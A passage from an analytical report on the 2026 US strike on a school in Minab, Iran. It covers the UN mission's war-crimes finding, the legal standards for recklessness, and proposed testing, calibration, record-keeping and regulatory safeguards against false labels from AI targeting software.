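The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, applied these rules to the Minab strike in a report published on 17 September 2026. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the experts interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. They asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" each allegation, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

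The mission attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles. It also cited media reports of the preliminary US inquiry, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*. Survivors said missiles struck the school twice. The experts concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and found no information that anyone was using it for military purposes.

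The mission noted that murals, school signs and play areas made the building's use plain, and that this information was public before the strike. It found that the United States had neither updated its records nor confirmed that the building was a military objective, and had not taken all the necessary precautions. Human Rights Watch had written in March, in *Middle East Conflict Attacks on Civilians and Harms to Children Must End* (2026), that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an association of judges and lawyers, condemned the attack as unlawful in the same month.

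A failure to take precautions breaches the law of war but is not automatically a war crime. The UN mission thought the US failure "went beyond mere negligence". The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission as saying that the United States struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acting recklessly". The mission therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects.

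The Straits Times also reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts of the Minab strike described here do not mention this intelligence. If the report is correct, planners had a second false or unverified belief about the school, besides the old database entry, and even more reason to check before the attack.

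The mission reached the same verdict on a second US strike that day, on a sports complex in Lamerd, but mainly for a different reason. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) describes the finding as one of disproportionate attack, based on the choice of a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. CENTCOM denies carrying out any strike on Lamerd.

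### The US response

The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

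None of these replies disputes the evidence about the school. Earlier statements were about intent. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and Hegseth has said that the United States would never target civilians. Both statements could be true even if the United States was reckless, as the mission alleged.

The mission sent three letters to Washington and got no answer, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. According to the mission's report, its conclusion does not draw on any US response or on the full results of the US investigation. This weakens the evidence about what individual planners knew, but the United States cannot fairly object to the lack of evidence because it could have provided it.

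### Objections to the war-crimes finding

Some of the critics are lawyers who do not wish to defend the war. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, but its author considers the US and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and has no doubt that both countries committed war crimes in it. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

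One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" in the Protocol mainly describes attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole district. The mission itself found that the missiles at Minab hit the building they were meant to hit. A lawyer could say that this was a direct attack on a civilian object by people who mistook it for a military one. That is a different offence, and it normally requires the attackers to know that the object is civilian. The mission can answer that someone who fires without checking whether a building is military has not really directed the attack at a military objective. That reading is defensible, but it brings many careless attacks close to the definition of a war crime.

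The evidence that people knew of the risk is also weak. The mission needed grounds to believe that they knew of a substantial risk, and the fact that the building was obviously a school shows only that they should have known. The general warnings that senior commanders reportedly ignored would help to prove that they knew, but the analyst's remark about this building reportedly never reached them.

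Before the Minab strike, and with the war in Ukraine in mind, Nasu (2025) warned in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that the destruction of civilian housing by rockets does not always mean that the attack was indiscriminate or that the attacker failed to do everything feasible. At Minab, however, the case for such a failure also rests on evidence of what a routine check would have found.

### Honest mistakes, negligence and recklessness

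Courts judge an attacker on the information available at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is usually a defence, so the legal result depends on what the planner knew and what a careful planner would have done. The table shows how this applies to a planner who sends missiles at a school that he believes, or supposedly believes, is a barracks.

| What the planner knew | Legal description | Probable result for the planner |
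|---|---|---|
| It was a school | Intentional attack on civilians | War crime |
| It might well be a school, and the planner went ahead anyway | Recklessness | War crime on the mission's view, but disputed |
| Nothing was wrong, though a careful planner would have checked | Negligence | Possible military discipline |
| Nothing was wrong, after proper checks | Reasonable mistake | No offence |

Most of the argument is about whether recklessness is enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime. The Galić judgment held that it is, but that mere negligence is not. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which the court's judges have read as excluding recklessness, and the United States is not a member of the court. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions the claim, often repeated by lawyers, that recklessness is enough under customary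 law. It begins with the US attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. In 2016 the US military disciplined 16 people over that attack but said it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Two legal articles disagree about whether individuals can be criminally liable for the Minab strike. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* accepts that the strike broke the law of war but argues that neither poor precautions nor the resulting errors are crimes for which an individual can be convicted. It also faults Iran for putting a school beside a naval base. That may be a breach, but under the Protocol one side's failures do not release the other from its duty to verify. The Lawfare article argues that people who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of a war crime, and that investigators should ask whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff helped make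 the attack possible.

Knowledge of a system's error rate can move a case from one row of the table to another. An officer who has seen test results showing that three labels in four are wrong, and who still attacks on the basis of such a label without checking it, is aware of a large risk. If the army never tested the software, the officer can more easily claim an honest mistake. Relying on intent and awareness alone therefore gives armies an incentive not to learn the error rate.

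### Commanders, states and developers

Command responsibility partly deals with that incentive. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about, or in some versions of the rule should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. But the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and it may be that none did if an analyst was careless, a planner was rushed and a lawyer was misinformed. Software is not a subordinate in law, so its false label does not count as a subordinate's crime.

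A general who orders more than 1,000 strikes in a day, knows that many files are old and skips vetting may be personally reckless. Prosecutors would still have to show what the general knew and connect that knowledge to the strike.

State responsibility is easier to establish because nobody has to identify the guilty official. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation for their breaches. More information also counts as available to a state than to an individual planner. A planner may not have had access to the 2019 remark about the Minab site, but the US government had it all along. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran called for full compensation for the victims and for independent investigations, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

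Enforcement is much weaker than the rule. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

Victims' families also sued the US government and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because US law bars such claims over combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the contractors. Developers of recognition software would probably rely on this ruling if they were sued in a US court. Criminal charges would be even harder to bring than civil claims, because prosecutors would normally have to show that a developer knowingly helped with a crime. A company that hid a known fault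 from the military would be in a weaker position than one that delivered what the contract specified and disclosed the software's limits.

### Whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators may be unable to predict their behaviour and it would then be unfair to hold them responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not control the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

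Governments usually reply that commanders remain answerable. In 2019, states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This reply is fairly strong for decision support systems, because a person chose to use the software, chose the threshold and approved the attack. Not knowing why a network produced a label does not excuse acting on it unchecked, just as an officer who cannot judge an informant's honesty still has to decide whether to rely on him.

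But even if people are answerable in principle, a court may be unable to convict any of them. Criminal courts look for one person who had both the necessary knowledge and the power to act, and targeting divides these among many people. The failures at Minab were spread in this way among analysts, reviewers and commanders, so a gap in criminal liability can arise even when a recogniser makes no error.

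AI can widen the accountability gap in practice. Staff may reasonably believe that software has run a check that never happened, as some CENTCOM personnel apparently did with Maven, and this makes recklessness harder to prove. Missing logs add to the difficulty. After the al-Qaim strike, CENTCOM could still name the commander in charge, but it could not tell the family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi whether software had helped pick the target in the strike that led to his death.

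## Testing and safeguards that reduce wrong labels

Better records would have let CENTCOM answer Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family, and some of the same records could expose a false label before a strike. But a safeguard against one kind of error may not prevent another. For example, retesting a recogniser does not correct an old database entry, and a new satellite image will not show that a militant has given his phone to his son.

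### Tests in the conditions of use

A useful test exposes the recogniser to the terrain, weather, viewing angles and civilian traffic found where a force will use it, and counts false labels separately from missed targets. The radar experiments strongly support testing in these conditions. Shaya's network lost three quarters of its accuracy when the scene changed, and a test in familiar scenes would not have revealed the drop.

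The test also has to be large. If a recogniser mislabels a share f of civilian vehicles, its chance of labelling n of them correctly without an error is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/f. A perfect score on 300 civilian vehicles therefore rules out only false-positive rates above 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If one vehicle in 100 is a rocket launcher and the recogniser has 90 percent sensitivity, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would still make more than half of its "launcher" labels wrong. Supporting a claim of 95 percent precision under those conditions would take a perfect score on about 6,300 civilian vehicles. These must be different vehicles, because repeated video frames of the same few buses are not independent tests.

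Few armies could stage such a test on a range. They could instead run the software in the field for several weeks without acting on its output, but someone would still have to determine what each vehicle really was. The results also become less useful when the front moves into a town or the enemy changes its camouflage.

### Calibration and the option to answer "unknown"

Engineers can correct an overconfident recogniser without retraining it by using temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T, before the softmax step. They choose the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on a set of checked examples. For the launcher with scores of 9, 5 and 4, a T of 4 lowers the confidence from 97.6 to 60 percent. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the recogniser makes as many mistakes as before, but the operator has a better idea of how often to expect them. With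 the Air Force's experimental algorithm of 2021, the operator would have seen a confidence near 25 percent instead of 90.

The crop sprayer's confidence also drops to 60 percent, because its scores differ by the same amounts as the launcher's. Calibration therefore does not separate unknown objects from known ones. A value of T that engineers chose using data from farmland may also be wrong for a city.

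The software needs to be able to leave unknown objects unclassified. The rejection methods that Lee and Kim tested were unreliable, so the outcome depends heavily on how the operator handles doubtful cases. In a design for submarine crews by Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, a warning appears over the main view when the classifier needs the user's help. Their design for guarding a military camp starts with coarse labels, such as "fast-moving vehicle" or "group of people", from a sensor that watches a wide area. Close-up cameras then give the officer live footage of the same spot, which adds new evidence to the first image. Both are design concepts, so they do not show how many mistakes real crews would catch.

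An "unknown" label is not a safeguard if the next person treats the contact as hostile. The crew of Vincennes was tracking Flight 655 as "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14.

### Sources, dates and expiry on the shared picture

Each identity label on the common operational picture could carry its source and time, which fusion software needs to discard repeated reports, along with the software version and the name of anyone who changed the label. An officer could then see, for example, that an apparent confirmation from division came from the brigade's own track, and investigators could later trace the label's history.

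In 2020, the Pentagon made "traceable" one of its five principles for AI. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise the principle as covering auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Adopting it was not enough. In 2024, CENTCOM could not tell whether AI had contributed to the strike at al-Qaim.

The display could also show when an identification is uncertain, for example by fading a symbol as the evidence for its identity gets older. The experiments on automation bias tested advice about one aircraft or one strike at a time, so they are weak evidence about whether a commander with hundreds of symbols on the screen would notice the fading.

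Automatic expiry removes a label that nobody has renewed. The right period depends on how quickly labels of that kind become false. If they become false at a constant rate λ, the share still correct after time t is exp(−λt), and about 1 percent will be wrong after 0.01/λ. If 1 percent is the limit, a label on a military building would last two years at a hypothetical rate of half a percent a year. If a tracker on a busy road jumps to the wrong vehicle about once every 20 hours, a label that depends on the track should last only 12 minutes.

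A "hostile" label can safely expire to "unknown", provided that "unknown" does not permit an attack. Labels that protect people, such as "friend" or "hospital", should instead stay in place, marked as old, until there is new evidence for removing them. If they reverted to "unknown", the object would lose protection merely because nobody had looked at it lately.

The expiry period also has to start from the date of the last evidence of military use, rather than the date of the last review. Analysts looked at the Minab building several more times after 2019, so a "last reviewed" date might have looked reassuringly recent. Even with the right start date, staff preparing for a war may face thousands of expired records at once and renew them in bulk without checking.

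Linking databases addresses a different part of the Minab failure, in which an analyst's remark was stored in a tool that wasn't connected to the target record. Software could search every system for notes near a target's coordinates and show them to the planner. But the nearest building hit in the Iranian compound was 74 metres from the school, so a search radius of 100 metres would have mixed notes about the two sites. A very small radius could miss a note with slightly wrong coordinates. A person would still have to read the notes and decide which building each described.

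### No-strike lists and searches for protected places

When somebody nominates a target, software can compare its position with the no-strike list and stop the process if it matches an entry. This check can catch a recogniser's mistake as well as a planner's, provided the list has the right entry. It fails when the list and the target record share a source, as they did in MIDB.

A separate search for schools and hospitals should use data that did not come from the target file, such as education ministry registers, commercial maps and recent images. Public maps are often incomplete in poor or rural areas, and war makes them less reliable. Doctors may set up a clinic in a warehouse, or displaced families may move into an office block, without any register recording the change, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a building is military.

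Aid organisations try to avoid being mistaken for targets by giving armed forces their locations and routes, but this helps only if the information reaches the crew that is about to fire. World Central Kitchen, a food charity, had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military before Israeli drones struck its marked convoy in Gaza in April 2024 and killed seven aid workers.

### Recognition of protected emblems

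The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects under special legal protection. A recogniser can learn to find these emblems in images much as it learns to find tanks. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article in Just Security, argues that US forces neglect this. According to the article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

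The article also argues that aid convoys can look military to software because they often use armoured vehicles, secure compounds and a lot of radio equipment, and stay in contact with armed groups to arrange safe passage. Many carry their own organisation's logo instead of one of the three emblems, so software would need to learn a large and changing set of logos. Just Security says that emblems "appear to be absent" from military training sets or count as background noise. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the training sets are mostly secret.

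The article proposes three main changes:

1. The Pentagon would require emblem recognition, and its operational test office would run pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Before using a system, each regional commander would also certify that testers had validated it for local aid groups and civilian conditions.
2. The ICRC would set up a working group on training data and standards for recognising emblems and aid workers.
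3. Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including those that only supported a human decision.

A pass/fail test would be cheap compared with most weapons testing, and a failure would be easy to understand. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office cut by about half in 2025, which would leave fewer people to do the work. The tests would also need realistic images with dust, damage, odd angles and darkness. The Israeli military's inquiry into the World Central Kitchen case said the drone crew could not see the logos on the roofs at night. Software analyzing the same video would probably have missed them too.

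Other ways of marking vehicles could help in the dark. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024), by researchers at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, looks at emblems for several parts of the spectrum, with fully autonomous warfare in mind. It says existing rules allow emblems visible to infrared devices, as well as light signals, radio signals and radar beacons. Just Security calls the ICRC's exploration of such an emblem an important step, but says the existing proposals face high technical hurdles to wide adoption. A beacon also reveals an ambulance's position to potential attackers.

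The ICRC's "digital emblem" would mark the computer systems and data of medical and humanitarian organisations as protected during cyber operations, according to the ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026). It would not help a drone recognise a hospital building.

An enemy can also misuse an emblem, for example by painting a red cross on a truck full of rockets. This would always work if the software could never nominate anything with an emblem and people had to obey it. The proposed test avoids part of the problem because it restricts only what the algorithm recommends. A person can still nominate the truck on other evidence, but would have to explain why the emblem was not decisive.

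Emblem recognition would have done little to protect the school at Minab, which had murals and school signs but was not a medical site. Just Security also suggests that software looking for signs of car bombs may have flagged the aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021 and a family's car in southern Lebanon in 2023, after people loaded water containers into them. The article acknowledges that outsiders cannot know this, and the public findings on Kabul do not list recognition software as a cause.

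### CNA's proposals for protecting civilians

CNA (formerly the Center for Naval Analyses) has made the fullest case that AI could reduce civilian harm. Lewis and Ilachinski used CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents to identify how attacks harm civilians, then looked for steps where existing AI techniques might help. They argue that the debate has focused on keeping AI from attacking civilians and has neglected the duty to take active precautions. They also point out that a precision-guided weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the target.

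They suggest starting with four functions. The last column of the table gives likely weaknesses.

| What the software would do | Error it addresses | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for people entering the target area | A crew fixed on the target overlooks them | People indoors, under trees or unlike those in the training images |
| Compare new images with those behind the estimate of civilian harm | Civilians have arrived since the estimate | The old images already showed the civilian use, but nobody recognised it |
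| Warn that a tracked vehicle may no longer be the original one | A threat vehicle and a civilian vehicle have been swapped | Both vehicles are the same model and colour |
| Find protected symbols | A crew misses a red cross or red crescent | The symbol is dirty, covered, unlit or misused |

The warning about swapped vehicles is the most directly relevant to false labels in the shared picture. Suppose a track breaks when a vehicle enters a tunnel, and the software resumes it on the wrong vehicle 2 percent of the time. A checking program compares images from before and after the tunnel, and raises a warning in 70 percent of swaps and 5 percent of correct matches. After a warning, the probability of a swap rises from 2 to 22 percent. That is ample reason not to fire until someone has looked again, though it is far from proof of a swap. Without a warning, the probability falls to about 0.6 percent,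 if the program is working and the images are clear enough to compare.

Comparing a new image with an older one might have helped at Minab, but only if the older one was taken early enough. A comparison with a 2013 image would have shown that walls, gates and a football pitch had been added, but a 2019 image might have shown little change because the school was already there.

Lewis and Ilachinski examined a strike in Afghanistan and concluded that several of their proposed applications could have addressed its root causes. In the Kabul strike of August 2021, an alert about people near the target might have drawn attention to the child visible about two minutes before the launch. But the team was wrong about the driver, and none of the four functions would have identified him. Nobody has suggested that the team was following a different car from the one it first suspected.

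Little evidence from actual use supports the proposals so far. Lewis and Ilachinski report that Australian forces had carried out field experiments on recognising protected symbols, which they say showed the function was useful, but their summary gives no detection rates. In 2022 they saw no armed forces trying to field systems for their value in protecting civilians. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike are a step toward using systems for that purpose.

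Developers now also offer decision support systems that predict the effects of a strike. ICRC (2026) describes tools that estimate direct and indirect harm by combining data on urban density and critical infrastructure with different impact scenarios. Such an estimate could show planners that bombing a power station would cut power to a hospital. But it cannot correct a false label on the target, and a precise-looking forecast of low civilian harm could make planners more confident about attacking a building they have misidentified.

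### Civilian-harm specialists and recorded reasons

Before a commander approves a target, civilian-harm specialists can check whether its label fits the surrounding area. They can notice a school that the target file omits, but only if they have time and take part in planning. After the staffing cuts, they did not take part in planning for Minab. No published trial compares strikes with and without their review, so the case for it rests mainly on the kind of evidence they use.

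The Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. New instructions will have limited effect if the staff who would carry them out are no longer there.

A simpler safeguard is to have a named person write down, before approval, what the object is, whose it is and why a force may attack it, with the source and date for each answer. In the case of the farmer's pickup, the entry for "whose it is" would have rested on an hour-old report about another white pickup, and writing that down would have made the weakness easy to see.

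Requiring staff to write down which evidence supports each part of a label guards against recogniser, database and fusion errors. It also gives investigators a record to examine. However, at five minutes each, reasons for 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, and hurried staff can paste the same sentence into every form. A reviewer who samples the forms and traces the evidence to its source would catch some of this copying.

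Recording the reason would also make Just Security's disclosure proposal workable, since the Pentagon cannot report which software contributed to a strike if nobody wrote it down. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent the Pentagon questions about "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" and about how it would stop adversaries from manipulating systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

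### Directive 3000.09 and decision support systems

Few of these safeguards are mandatory for US targeting software. The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon must follow but its leaders can rewrite. Its current public version, as far as is known, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including a recogniser that guides a missile to its target, and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful.

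Software that only recommends targets to staff probably does not count as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as one, which would require a new definition. Gallego's question also lists decision support systems separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. A lawyer could still argue that Maven is part of a weapon system when a user can select a detection and order an attack in the same program, but the public text does not settle the question.

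The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later differ substantially from what they approved. This rule is sensible because recognisers can fail on new terrain. But it is a rule for autonomous weapons, and a recogniser that feeds Maven could apparently be moved from desert to city without such a review.

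Even for weapons, the rule may have had little effect. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense quoted a statement that no system had yet been required to go through the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

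No official report giving Maven's false-positive rate by sensor, terrain or object type appears to be public.

The policy may change soon. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. In mid-August, before the 3 September deadline, the Department of War's own list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a separate move in Congress in July, but the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

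Some AI companies set their own limits on military use. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that these "red lines" are a remarkably low bar because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A company could respect such a limit and still supply software that fills a target list with wrong labels for people to approve.

The revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. According to NDTV, the document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the military did move towards monitoring, checks at nomination and approval would have to happen before the system started, or a person would have to notice the error in time to stop the action.

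### The 2026 UN review conference

International talks have not produced binding rules either. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

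The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed to an October resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, describes a failed attempt by Brazil and six other countries to start negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments.

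The accounts of the agreement mention no standard for identification, such as a maximum rate of false labels or a duty to test on civilian objects. The experts could still propose one by 2028. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people. The second ban would keep weapons from classifying people as fighters without human judgment, the identification sensors are least able to make. It would probably not cover a list like Lavender's, where software marks the names and an officer approves each one.
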